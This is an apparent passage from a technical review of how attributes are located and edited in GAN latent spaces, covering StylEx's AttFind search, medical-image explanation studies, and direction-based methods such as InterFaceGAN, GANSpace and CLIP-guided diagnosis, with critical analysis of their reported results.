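The scores for unaligned faces are less certain because the classifiers were trained on aligned ones. Alaluf and colleagues worked around this by replacing the first layer's code, which largely sets the position of the face, with its average. They also tried to score W+ by combining random w codes, as Wu and colleagues had done, but judged the scores unreliable because the faces looked so unnatural. Inverting photographs was also harder. With the better of two encoders, the similarity between the original person and the reconstruction fell from 0.66 in StyleGAN2 to 0.60.

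*LatentSwap3D* (Simsar, Tonioni and colleagues, 2022) measured the three-dimensional generators. The scores are rougher than those for StyleGAN2 because the team used only 10,000 faces per model, which gave the probes few examples for each of several thousand coordinates. For EG3D, the effective number of coordinates per attribute depends on whether W means the usual 512 numbers or the 7,168 that the team edited. Either way, attributes are spread over many coordinates despite high disentanglement.

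π-GAN and MVCGAN have the highest completeness in the table, but a traversal can still fail in them. Their S coordinates set the frequency and phase of sine functions. Raising a phase by a full cycle brings back the original output, and raising it by less may reverse the effect that the analyst wants. Simsar, Tonioni and colleagues therefore don't slide coordinates at all. They rank them with a random forest, then copy the values of the top-ranked ones together from a similar face that has the attribute. In π-GAN, this made 88 per cent of a set of mostly unsmiling faces smile, compared with 81 per cent for InterFaceGAN's direction.

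## Searching one coordinate at a time for what a classifier uses

StylEx, which explains classifiers with edited photographs, searches StyleSpace for single coordinates that change a classifier's decision. Its published description is detailed enough to show where low disentanglement and low completeness would make its results misleading. *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) states the system's assumption that changing one attribute does not affect the others. The StyleSpace scores for StyleGAN2 suggest that this is only roughly true, since a typical coordinate affected 2.4 attributes and a typical attribute depended on about three coordinates.

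### Training a generator for one classifier

StylEx trains a new generator for each classifier, so that the generator learns to draw the details on which that classifier relies. According to *Explaining in Style*, an encoder E converts a photograph x to a code w, and the system appends the classifier's output C(x) to that code. Affine transformations turn the longer code into StyleSpace coordinates, from which the generator G draws a copy x′ of the photograph. The training loss is

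L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The first two terms are StyleGAN2's own: the adversarial loss, which rewards realistic images, and a penalty that keeps the generator's response to small steps in the code even. L_rec compares the copy with the photograph in three ways: pixel by pixel, by a measure of visual similarity, and by the codes that the encoder gives them. The classifier loss,

L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)),

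is zero when the classifier gives the copy the same probabilities as the photograph. If the copy of a diseased retina looks healthy to the classifier, this term grows.

The classifier loss makes the generator keep the attributes that the classifier uses, but it depends only on the images, so it can be equally low whether one coordinate or fifty control a sign of disease. Appending C(x) might encourage attributes to spread across coordinates, because every StyleSpace coordinate becomes a weighted sum that can include the classifier's output. The StylEx team added this input to bring more of the classifier's attributes into StyleSpace, but did not measure its effect on completeness.

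### AttFind, step by step

Suppose we want to know what makes an age classifier answer "old". The search, called AttFind, starts with a set of images that the classifier does not call old, a threshold t and a maximum number of attributes M. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each image x, change one coordinate s by a fixed amount, once upwards and once downwards. Record how much each change raises the logit for "old".
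2. For each coordinate and direction, average the result over the images.
3. Discard any coordinate that raises the average in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
5. Remove the images on which this change raised the logit by more than t. The selected coordinate counts as their explanation.
6. Repeat with the remaining images and coordinates until M coordinates have been selected or no images are left.

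Every edit starts from the original image, so AttFind never tests two coordinates together. Later rounds only average the same measurements over fewer images.

Removing images helps AttFind to find attributes that affect the logit on only a minority of them. Suppose that glasses raise the logit by 2 on 90 per cent of the faces, a moustache raises it by 2 on the other 10 per cent, and lighter skin raises it by 0.5 on all of them. The averages are 1.8, 0.2 and 0.5. With t = 1, AttFind selects glasses first and removes the 90 per cent of faces that they affect. The moustache averages 2 on the remaining faces, so it comes second, whereas ranking by the original averages would have put it last.

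AttFind does not list everything the classifier uses. If glasses raised the logit by 2 on every face, the search would stop after one attribute, however many others the classifier used.

### Where attributes drop out

The table shows the results for five kinds of coordinate when a search moves each one by two standard deviations. The first two rows use the earlier classifier with score a + 0.6b, where a is spread evenly over sixteen coordinates. The other rows are separate examples.

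| Coordinate | Average change when raised | Average change when lowered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only one for b | +1.2 | −1.2 | selected first |
| one of sixteen that share a | +0.5 | −0.5 | ranked below b |
| one of an exclusive-or pair for glasses | +1.5 | +1.5 | discarded |
| one of two that must both rise to add a hat | 0 | 0 | never selected |
| mixes an attribute the classifier uses with one it ignores | +1.4 | −1.4 | selected |

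What happens to the spread attribute, a, depends on the threshold t. With t = 1, b's coordinate explains every image, so the search ends before selecting any of a's coordinates, even though a is the more important attribute. With t = 1.5, b's coordinate explains no images, so they all stay in the search. If M = 10, the other nine places go to coordinates that each produce a faint version of the same change. An analyst who noticed the resemblance could still discover a.

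The exclusive-or pair fails for a different reason. Suppose none of the starting faces has glasses, so the two coordinates are either both low or both high. Raising the first coordinate adds glasses to the faces where both are low, and lowering it adds glasses to the faces where both are high. If glasses raise the logit by 3 and the two groups are equally large, the average change in the logit is +1.5 in both directions. When we averaged over all faces earlier, the effect cancelled because some faces lost their glasses. Here it doesn't cancel, but step 3 discards it.

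Step 3 makes sense because a large move in either direction can ruin an image, and the classifier's response to a ruined image means little. But the averages alone cannot distinguish ruined images from an exclusive-or code. The rule can also discard a clean coordinate if both of its extremes are signs of the class. For example, it would discard a brightness coordinate if the classifier treated both very dark and very pale X-rays as abnormal.

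AttFind does not filter out mixed coordinates, which change several attributes at once, because it measures the change in the classifier's output and not the number of attributes that changed in the picture. The analyst then has to work out which of the visible changes affected the classifier.

### Combining coordinates for one photograph

AttFind produces a list of coordinates for a whole class. To explain the decision on a single photograph, StylEx can try each listed coordinate separately and show the ones with the strongest effect. The StylEx team calls this Independent selection. In *[Re] Explaining in Style*, Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022) did this for one face with the published age model. They labelled the five strongest changes as glasses, white hair, neck coverage, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Two of the five coordinates whitened the hair, so this attribute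 was probably spread across more than one coordinate.

Subset selection looks for coordinates that work together. It starts with the strongest change, then repeatedly adds the change that increases the effect most, until the classifier's decision flips. In the team's leaf example, three changes that each had a small effect flipped the decision when combined. This greedy search can therefore recover an attribute split across several coordinates if their effects add up and AttFind has listed them.

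The explanation may still be misleading. For example, a classifier might compute the score a + 0.6b and flip its decision when the score rises above zero. If a had its own coordinate, raising it by two standard deviations would add 2 to the score, enough to flip the decision for a face that scores −1.9. If a is instead spread over sixteen coordinates, the greedy search first raises b, which brings the score to −0.7, and then adds two of a's coordinates to reach +0.3. For the same classifier and face, the explanation now consists of b and two faint changes instead of a.

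The greedy search misses the hat because neither of its coordinates has any effect alone, so the search selects neither. The exclusive-or pair would be easy to detect on one photograph, since changing either coordinate in the right direction adds the glasses, but AttFind has already removed the pair from the list. Searching all of StyleSpace separately for each photograph, as Lang and Mosseri describe, would avoid this loss if the analyst kept coordinates whose useful direction varies from face to face.

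### How often ten coordinates flip a decision

The StylEx team took 1,000 random images for each classifier and counted how many changed class when they modified up to ten coordinates. They also tested AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2 and tested the ranking method that Wu and colleagues had used to find StyleSpace channels for known attributes. The table gives the percentage of images that changed class.

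| Classifier | Classifier-specific generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, Wu and colleagues' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Perceived age | 93.9 | 93.0 | 16.9 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2 | 58.2 | 14.6 |
| Perceived gender | 83.2 | 82.7 | 14.3 |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0 | 15.7 | 1.0 |

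Nearly all the improvement on faces came from the search. The older method looks for coordinates with unusual values, but those coordinates need not affect the classifier. Training the generator for the classifier made a large difference on leaves, wild cats and retinas, but no detectable one on faces, where the gains of 0.5 and 0.9 points are within the sampling error for 1,000 images.

A high flip rate shows that moving ten coordinates is often enough to change a decision, but not that each attribute has its own coordinate. In the example with t = 1.5, a is spread over sixteen coordinates, yet moving nine of them along with b's coordinate would raise the score by 5.7, enough to flip almost any decision.

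The 0 per cent for retinas has a different cause. When the team trained the generator without the classifier, all its retinal images were classified as "healthy". Its output lacked the signs of disease, so moving several coordinates together would probably not have helped.

An analyst can tell whether an attribute is missing from the latent space or spread across several coordinates by encoding an image of a diseased retina and classifying the reconstruction. If the classifier still labels the reconstruction diseased, the code contains what the classifier needs. Changing all the coordinates from a healthy reconstruction's values to the diseased one's would then change the decision, even if changing any single coordinate did not. If the classifier labels the reconstruction healthy, either the generator cannot depict the disease or the encoder failed to find the right code.

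For leaves and wild cats, we cannot tell from the flip rates alone which problem the special training solved. It may have added missing attributes or made existing ones easier to control with a few coordinates. The team favours the first explanation for leaves, because the signs of disease are subtle and confined to small areas.

Cats and dogs had the lowest rate, but changing forty coordinates flipped 94 per cent of the decisions. The team says the two animals differ in so many ways that ten changes are not enough. Spreading could also contribute, because an attribute split over four coordinates needs four moves to change fully. If animal attributes took about 3.3 coordinates each, as face attributes did in StyleGAN2, the forty coordinates would cover only about twelve attributes. One could decide between the explanations by checking whether the forty coordinates produce forty different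 changes or several versions of the same few.

Some flips may also come from damaged images. In a second replication, also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) found that images became less realistic as they changed more attributes. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A decision that flips only after forty changes is therefore weaker evidence about the classifier than one that flips after a single change.

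### What people saw

To find out whether people could recognise the attributes, the StylEx team showed them animations of single coordinates changing. Two animations on the left showed the same coordinate. On the right, one animation showed that coordinate and another showed a different one. Participants chose the match, so guessing would be right half the time. The test used the six strongest coordinates from each method.

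| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' ranking | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91% | 92% |
| Cats or dogs | 65% | 93% |

The result for cats and dogs is some evidence that attributes are not heavily spread among the first six coordinates, because people could tell those coordinates' effects apart. The result does not cover the other 34 coordinates.

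Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the strongest coordinate of the age classifier. With the older ranking, this was true of fewer than half of the coordinates.

Both tests can miss a coordinate that mixes attributes. If a coordinate lengthens the hair and thickens the eyebrows on every face, people will match its animations easily, because the combination is always the same. Asking for the single most prominent change also encourages them to write "hair" and leave out the eyebrows. The tests are better at detecting coordinates whose effect varies from one face to another.

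Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated both tests, with 30 people in each. Participants chose the right animation 94 per cent of the time for gender and 98 per cent for age. In the description test, at least 70 per cent of participants used the same word for five of the seven face coordinates and for all three coordinates from the animal classifier. The most common words for the other two face coordinates were "bright", used by 37 per cent, and "tooth", used by 30 per cent.

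They also rebuilt the model in different software and loaded Google's trained weights. AttFind again found skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour as the top four attributes for age. This is a good check of the search program, but because it reuses the weights, it does not test whether a newly trained generator would give the same list. Wrinkles are not among the four. The classifier may make little use of them, or their effect may be spread across several coordinates.

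Training from scratch went less well. Van de Geijn and colleagues used small images of handwritten 8s and 9s, and some runs did not converge. The converged model they present learned from a classifier that always output "8", so it was effectively trained without a classifier. They ran out of time to test what classifier-specific training adds.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues trained their own models on three datasets at reduced resolution and ran a study with 54 people. They concluded that the attributes were distinct, sufficient to flip decisions and, to some degree, identifiable. The low image quality prevents a direct comparison with the original numbers, but their study is better evidence that the method works with newly trained generators.

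### Medical images

The most ambitious use of StylEx is *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024), a study of eight classifiers of retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Some classifiers detected conditions that doctors can see in these images, such as cataracts. Others predicted things that doctors are not trained to read from them, such as smoking status from a retinal photograph.

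The generator's StyleSpace had 5,952 coordinates. Lang and colleagues dropped the first 2,048, which belong to the first two layers, because changing them tended to have coarse and often unrealistic effects. They moved each of the other 3,904 up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, producing about 7.8 million edited images per classifier. Testing every pair of these coordinates the same way would take about 30 billion images.

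Lang and colleagues used a different selection rule from AttFind's. For each coordinate, they counted the images on which the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15. A coordinate passed if this happened on more than about 10 per cent of the images in both classes, or on twice that share in one class. They adjusted the percentage by hand to leave roughly ten coordinates per classifier. The two directions also had to have opposite effects, so an exclusive-or pair would fail this rule too.

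The long step makes spread attributes easier to detect. If sixteen coordinates share an attribute evenly, moving one of them by four standard deviations shifts the attribute by one standard deviation, while AttFind's step in the table shifts it by half of one. But a normally distributed coordinate is that far from its average only about once in 16,000 draws, so the long step is more likely to produce unrealistic images. Dropping the first two layers reduces this risk but misses any attribute that only those layers control.

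Between three and nine coordinates passed for each classifier, 42 in all. An expert in each field then chose 15 for a panel to discuss, partly by leaving out coordinates that seemed to make a similar change in different places. Discussing only one of these similar coordinates is reasonable when time is short, but a single attribute may be spread across them, and the effect of one coordinate would then understate how much the classifier relies on that attribute.

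The panels included ophthalmologists or a radiologist, machine-learning engineers, and specialists in epidemiology, social science and how people use technology. The clinicians first described what changed in the images. The panel members then reviewed the notes independently and met to discuss possible reasons. The table summarises the main findings.

| Classifier | Changes that raised its score | The panel's interpretation |
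|---|---|---|
| Cataract | spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the retina | known signs |
| High blood pressure | narrower retinal arteries | known sign |
| Smoking | wider retinal veins | known association |
| Male sex, from the retina | more visible blood vessels behind the retina | opposite to earlier research; perhaps due to the dataset |
| Low haemoglobin | fainter vessels on the surface of the eye; thicker eyeliner | known sign; confounding with sex |
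| Poor control of blood sugar | paler eyelid margins; thinner pale ring around the cornea | possible gland disease; selection of patients |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | larger left side of the heart; wider upper chest cavity between the lungs; darker image | two known signs; use of portable machines |
| Black patient, from a chest X-ray | more conspicuous bones; smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | cause of the first unknown; the other two probably confounders |

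The known signs are the best evidence that the method works, because the search found them without labels for them. The eyeliner result shows how the method can expose a bad shortcut. Low haemoglobin is more common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner coordinate also raised the classifier's score for female sex, so the classifier may be using eyeliner as a proxy for sex. But if that coordinate also changed the colour of the eyelid slightly, the classifier could be responding to the colour, even though the make-up is easier for a viewer to notice. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would be a more direct test.

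The corneal ring shows why it helps to know where the data came from. A thicker ring lowered the score, although the clinicians had expected the opposite because the ring and high blood-sugar readings both usually become more common with age. Researchers who knew the dataset pointed out that the screening programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of age against blood sugar and eye disease supported this explanation.

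The collarbones had a similar explanation. They appear higher on portable X-rays, which hospitals often take at the bedside. In this dataset, portable-style images made up 76 per cent of images from white patients and 69 per cent of images from Black patients, although the panel had expected them to be more common among Black patients because of higher hospitalisation rates. The classifier could have learned to associate high collarbones with white patients, but Lang and colleagues say a complete explanation needs more work.

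These examples also show how flexible explanations can be after the fact. The panel had reasons to expect the opposite direction for both attributes, then found plausible explanations for the actual one. It did not review randomly chosen coordinates for comparison, which would have indicated how often experts find a convincing explanation for a change that hardly affects the classifier.

Lang and colleagues present the interpretations as hypotheses and state that the method was not designed to establish causes. They advise against using it in clinical practice to explain individual predictions. They report that experts could not describe or make sense of some changes, and that large moves can produce unrealistic images. The method suits standardised images better than photographs with varied backgrounds and poses. The datasets were not representative of their countries' populations. Training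 took eight days on four specialised processors.

Their account of the chest X-rays is inconsistent about exposure. In the results, they describe darker, over-exposed images as raising the abnormality score, but in the abstract and discussion they attribute the same effect to low exposure. Anyone following up this hypothesis would need to go back to the edited images.

### More recent searches

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) criticises StylEx for needing a new GAN for each classifier and for finding a limited range of attributes, which may omit some that strongly affect the score. Researchers still test one coordinate at a time, including in models that do not generate photographs.

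*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) applies the idea to a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will develop. In one task, where a simulated cup has to catch a ball, the experimenters generated 2,500 pairs of predicted movements for each coordinate of the code that describes the environment. One movement in each pair used the original code, and the other used the code with that coordinate moved by a standard deviation. They then trained an ensemble of three classifiers to tell the two sets apart, and ranked the coordinates by how well the ensemble did so.

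This ranking measures whether a coordinate changes the predictions at all, so it can detect effects that nobody thought to label. It still works less well when an attribute is spread over several coordinates, because each coordinate then changes the predictions less. It could also miss an exclusive-or pair, because the feature the pair encodes might be equally common in both sets.

Two further medical examples use the same kind of edit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, a review, describes a model that encodes embryo images in a small number of disentangled coordinates. Changing one coordinate shows how the predicted score would respond if a single visible trait improved or worsened. *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes* moved each coordinate of an autoencoder trained on eye images by four standard deviations in both directions.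 Many of the moves produced diffuse changes that were hard to interpret, which could be due to mixed coordinates or to real patterns too subtle for people to recognise.

The newest classifier explanations still test one component at a time, but they use learned components instead of StyleSpace coordinates. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) reverses one component of an image's code at a time. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) ranks components by their effect on a classifier and checks whether each edit flips the classifier's decision.

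## Searching along directions instead of single coordinates

A search can change many coordinates at once by moving the code along a direction. If n is a vector of length 1, the edited code is

z′ = z + αn,

where α is the size of the step. For the earlier attribute a, spread evenly over sixteen coordinates, low completeness then does no harm, because the direction that weights all sixteen equally acts like a single coordinate for a.

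The difficulty is choosing the direction n. A code with 512 coordinates has 512 axes to try but infinitely many directions, so the search needs a criterion. Researchers have chosen directions using labels, the amount of variation along each direction, a classifier's response, and written descriptions.

### Directions from labels and from variation

To find a direction for glasses, *InterFaceGAN* scores 500,000 generated faces with an attribute predictor and keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring. It then fits a hyperplane, a flat boundary, between the codes of the two groups and uses the vector perpendicular to it as the direction. For PGGAN, the boundaries correctly classified more than 95 per cent of held-out faces from the extreme groups and more than 75 per cent of the faces that the selection had left out.

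Other methods need no labels. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) applies principal component analysis to a large sample of StyleGAN's w codes, and a person then names each component by its effect. The method would find nothing in Z, because the codes there vary equally in every direction. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first component mainly changed gender, but the second mixed gender with head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Even with layers restricted, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, which Härkönen and colleagues think may reflect marketing photographs.

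Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, work from the generator's weights alone. The generator's first step computes Az + b, so adding αn to the code adds αAn to the result, whatever the image. They look for the unit vectors that maximise

‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn,

which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. The calculation takes less than a second. *OptGAN* (2022) describes it as roughly principal component analysis of the weights instead of the codes.

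Both methods favour attributes that change a lot, and both have trouble with glasses. Shen and Zhou's best direction for glasses in PGGAN was also their direction for gender. It raised the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46, but the glasses score by only 0.09. They explain that glasses are too small a variation to meet their criterion. *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that GANSpace offers no control for glasses in StyleGAN2. The search of single StyleSpace channels had found four such controls, so being able to combine coordinates does not help if the search criterion excludes the attribute.

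### Searching for an unknown bias

An analyst who wants to explain a classifier can use the classifier's response as the criterion. Li and Xu (2021) do this in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*. Given a classifier that predicts a target attribute, such as gender, they look for another attribute that changes its prediction, without guessing in advance what that attribute is.

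They represent the unknown attribute by a hyperplane with a perpendicular vector w_b and an offset. The search starts from a random hyperplane and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random code and project it onto the hyperplane.
2. Take N evenly spaced steps along w_b, from one side of the hyperplane to the other, and generate an image at each.
3. Record the classifier's probability P_i for each image.
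4. Adjust the hyperplane by gradient descent so that these probabilities change more.

The fourth step minimises the total variation loss,

L_V = −log [ (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i |P_{i+1} − P_i| ].

The loss falls as the average change between neighbouring images grows. Because the loss uses absolute values, a direction can have a low loss even if it raises the probability for some faces and lowers it for others. The search could therefore detect the exclusive-or pair that AttFind discards.

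Searching with this loss alone tends to recover the target attribute. Suppose a gender classifier computes the score t + 0.3h, where t is gender and h is hair length, and their directions in the latent space are perpendicular. The unit direction that raises the score fastest raises t by 0.96 and h by 0.29. This is close to the gender direction, so the analyst learns only that the classifier responds to gender.

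Li and Xu therefore add an orthogonalisation penalty,

L_⊥ = w_b · w_t + Σ_k w_b · w_k,

where w_t is the direction of the target and the w_k are the directions of any biases that the analyst already knows about. The full loss is L_V + λL_⊥. The printed formula has no absolute-value signs, so taken literally it would reward the reverse of the gender direction. Presumably it is meant to bring each product close to zero. In the example, a direction perpendicular to t changes only hair length. The penalty requires labels for the target and for every known bias, but none for the attribute that the search is trying to find.

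### The test with planted biases

Li and Xu tested the method on dSprites and on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. They trained each classifier on data in which one factor agreed with the target 90 per cent of the time. For example, the training data for a shape classifier might contain mostly large hearts and small squares. They used five kinds of VAE as generators, each with ten coordinates.

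The paper reports 480 settings, but there are 60 combinations of target, planted bias and generator for SmallNORB and 100 for dSprites, or 160 in total. Counting each combination once for each of the three methods would give 480.

The first baseline uses single VAE coordinates as its candidate directions. It discards the coordinate closest to the target's direction and picks whichever of the others changes the classifier's output most. The second baseline learns its candidate directions with the Hessian penalty and chooses among them in the same way. The table gives the absolute cosine between the chosen direction and each of the two true directions, which is 1 when they lie on the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. The last column gives the share of settings in which the method had the largest difference between the two cosines.

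| Dataset and method | Cosine with planted bias | Cosine with target | Settings led |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB: single coordinate | 0.21 | 0.16 | 17% |
| SmallNORB: Hessian penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | 32% |
| SmallNORB: hyperplane search | 0.23 | 0.10 | 52% |
| dSprites: single coordinate | 0.11 | 0.13 | 22% |
| dSprites: Hessian penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | 41% |
| dSprites: hyperplane search | 0.17 | 0.13 | 37% |

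The first column does not support Li and Xu's conclusion that their method accurately discovers the bias. In ten dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of 0.26 with any fixed direction, so none of the methods came closer to the planted bias than chance. The hyperplane search's advantage comes mostly from avoiding the target. The poor match with the bias may be partly due to how the true directions were defined. The researchers used linear fits and forced them to be perpendicular to one another, but a VAE need not arrange its factors that way.

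On SmallNORB, moving along the true direction of the planted bias changed the classifier's probability by an average of 0.06 per step, and moving along the target's direction changed it by 0.05. Moving along the direction the search found changed it by 0.13. Li and Xu attribute the larger change to directions that vary both attributes at once.

### The test on faces

For faces, Li and Xu studied two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FFHQ, with two StyleGANs. Nobody knew the classifiers' real biases, so they took InterFaceGAN's directions for age, smiling, glasses and pose, and treated the one that changed the classifier's output most as the correct answer. The table gives the absolute cosine with that direction.

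| Classifier's data | Generator's data | Hessian penalty | Hyperplane search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA-HQ | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| FFHQ | CelebA-HQ | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| FFHQ | FFHQ | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The code has 512 coordinates, so the absolute cosine between a random direction and a fixed one would average 0.035 and exceed 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Only the cosine of 0.28 is clearly better than chance. The search did avoid the target, with cosines to it of 0.004 or less.

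The cosine is a strict measure, because a direction can include many coordinates that hardly affect the picture, so it is useful to also test what people see. Li and Xu listed age, glasses, pose and smiling as known biases, searched again, and asked ten people to name what changed. In three of the four settings, the most common answers were baldness or hair length, and lighting. In the fourth, the most common answer was age, which the penalty should have excluded, followed by skin tone. Hair length is a believable answer, since Balakrishnan and colleagues had found by other means that it affected their gender classifiers.

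For classifiers of objects and scenes, the search found the shade of a cat's fur, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the number of beds in a bedroom. Each generator produced images of only one category, so the target could not change and the search needed no penalty. The method's main value is in suggesting attributes like these, which few analysts would have thought to test.

### Why a direction gathers several attributes

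A search that maximises the classifier's response will usually find a mixture of attributes. Suppose the gender classifier's score is t + 0.3h + 0.2l, where t is gender, h is hair length and l is lighting. Among directions perpendicular to t, hair length alone changes the score by 0.3 per unit step and lighting alone by 0.2. The best direction raises h by 0.83 and l by 0.55, which changes the score by 0.36. The penalty removes gender but leaves the two biases combined, even if each has its own clean coordinate. Li and Xu's traversals show this kind of mixing, since their lighting direction also changed beards.

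The analyst could add hair length to the known attributes and search again, but only after recognising it in the mixture and collecting labels for it. The penalty can also make the search miss a bias whose direction is close to the target's. If the hair-length direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the gender direction, no direction perpendicular to gender can have a cosine above 0.6 with hair length. Li and Xu use a soft penalty partly for this reason, and report that the search failed to find the bias under a strict constraint.

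Labels do not prevent mixing either. Suppose two attributes in Z are the weighted sums n₁ · z and n₂ · z, where n₁ and n₂ have length 1. Since the coordinates of z are independent and have variance 1, the correlation between the attributes equals n₁ · n₂. If the correlation is 0.6, a step of 1 along n₁ also raises the second attribute by 0.6.

### Conditioning and balanced sampling

*InterFaceGAN* offers a remedy, which is to subtract the overlap:

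n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂.

This conditions the edit on the second attribute, holding it fixed. With a correlation of 0.6, a step of 1 along the new direction, rescaled to length 1, raises the first attribute by 0.8 instead of 1, so getting the same increase requires a longer step.

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, balance the sample before computing the direction. In a random sample from PGGAN, most faces with glasses are old men and most faces without are young women, so a boundary between the two groups also separates them by age and gender. They therefore select about equally many faces with each combination of glasses, gender, smile and age, and use the difference between the average codes of the faces with and without glasses as the direction.

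In the two-attribute model, this gives the same direction as conditioning. If the second attribute has the same average in both groups, the difference between the average codes must be perpendicular to n₂. The results are indeed similar. The table shows how much the scores for three of the four attributes changed. The score for smiling changed by at most 0.07 in every row.

| Generator, direction and method | Glasses | Gender | Age |
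|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, glasses: separating hyperplane | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| PGGAN, glasses: with conditioning | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| PGGAN, glasses: balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| PGGAN, age: separating hyperplane | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| PGGAN, age: with conditioning | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| PGGAN, age: balanced sample | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| StyleGAN's W, glasses: separating hyperplane | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
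| StyleGAN's W, glasses: balanced sample | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Without a remedy, PGGAN's age direction changed gender twice as much as age. Both remedies removed most of the side effects. The side effects were smaller in W, but balancing still reduced the gender direction's effect on smiling from 0.22 to 0.10.

Both remedies protect only the attributes on the analyst's list, and balancing becomes harder as the list grows. Four yes-or-no attributes have 16 combinations, while ten have 1,024, and some will be very rare. Doubinsky and colleagues generated a million PGGAN faces to choose 1,000 balanced ones. When they chose 10,000, there weren't enough faces with the rare combinations, and the side effects grew. As in *InterFaceGAN*, the same predictor labels the faces and scores the edits.

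### Paths that bend

*InterFaceGAN* found that the attribute directions in W are already almost perpendicular, so conditioning has little effect there. Even so, ageing a face could still add glasses. One explanation is that the right direction differs from face to face, so no fixed direction can change one attribute alone in every face.

Han, Yang and Fu (2021), in *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search*, therefore compute a new direction at every step. They use the gradient of an attribute classifier, which is the direction that changes the attribute fastest from the current code. They blend this gradient with a fixed direction for the attribute being edited, and use the gradient alone for the attribute being protected. A score that combines successful changes with preserved attributes was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for fixed directions. The 100 participants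 in a user study were satisfied with 70 per cent of the edits, compared with 62 per cent for InterFaceGAN and 35 per cent for GANSpace.

Chen and colleagues train a small network to predict attributes from the code, using only 30 examples of each attribute value, and follow its gradient. To protect other attributes, they hold fixed the 50 to 250 coordinates that those attributes depend on most. This works only if the attributes depend on partly different coordinates. In the rotated code, where age and glasses depend equally on the same two coordinates, protecting glasses would leave no coordinates for changing age.

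A curved path can also follow a cyclic attribute, such as rotation, but a straight direction cannot. Chen and colleagues turned cars in steps of 45 degrees, although they report some failures with rotation.

### Describing the attribute in words

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces labels with text, using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. The user lists attributes such as "bangs" or "lipstick". For "bangs", for example, the system subtracts CLIP's representation of "a face" from that of "a face with bangs" and converts the difference into a direction in StyleSpace. It then adjusts the strength of the edit along each direction to change the classifier's output as much as possible, while trying to preserve the attribute the classifier is supposed to detect.

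The conversion relies on measurements of what each channel does when moved alone, and it drops channels whose effects fall below a threshold. It can combine several channels, but it could miss an attribute that requires two channels to move together, or one spread over so many channels that each channel's effect falls below the threshold.

To check for mixing, Luo and colleagues edited 1,000 images for each attribute and recorded how much CLIP's score for every listed attribute changed. In the resulting confusion matrix, the intended attribute usually changed most. This evidence is weakened because CLIP both guided the edits and scored them, so if CLIP confuses two attributes, the matrix may not show it.

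In a more convincing test, Luo and colleagues planted a bias by training an age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs, 10,000 older people without bangs, and only 100 people from each of the other two combinations. The system correctly ranked bangs as the most influential attribute. With a generator trained with attribute labels, bangs again ranked first, but sensitivity to the other attributes was lower, which Luo and colleagues attribute to that generator's cleaner latent space.

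The choice of words limits which of a classifier's sensitivities the method can find. Edits using five attributes flipped 62 per cent of an age classifier's decisions, and adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91 per cent.

### When the extra freedom helps

Chen and colleagues compare directions with single channels most directly. They took 3,000 StyleGAN2 faces near the decision boundaries of four classifiers and edited each until a chosen attribute's label changed. An edit counted as a success only if the other three labels stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded.

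| Method | Gender | Smile | Glasses | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single StyleSpace channel | 8 | 74 | 35 | 0.3 |
| GANSpace | 28 | 61 | no control | 0.6 |
| InterFaceGAN | 59 | 90 | 59 | 56 |
| Bending path | 69 | 93 | 66 | 61 |

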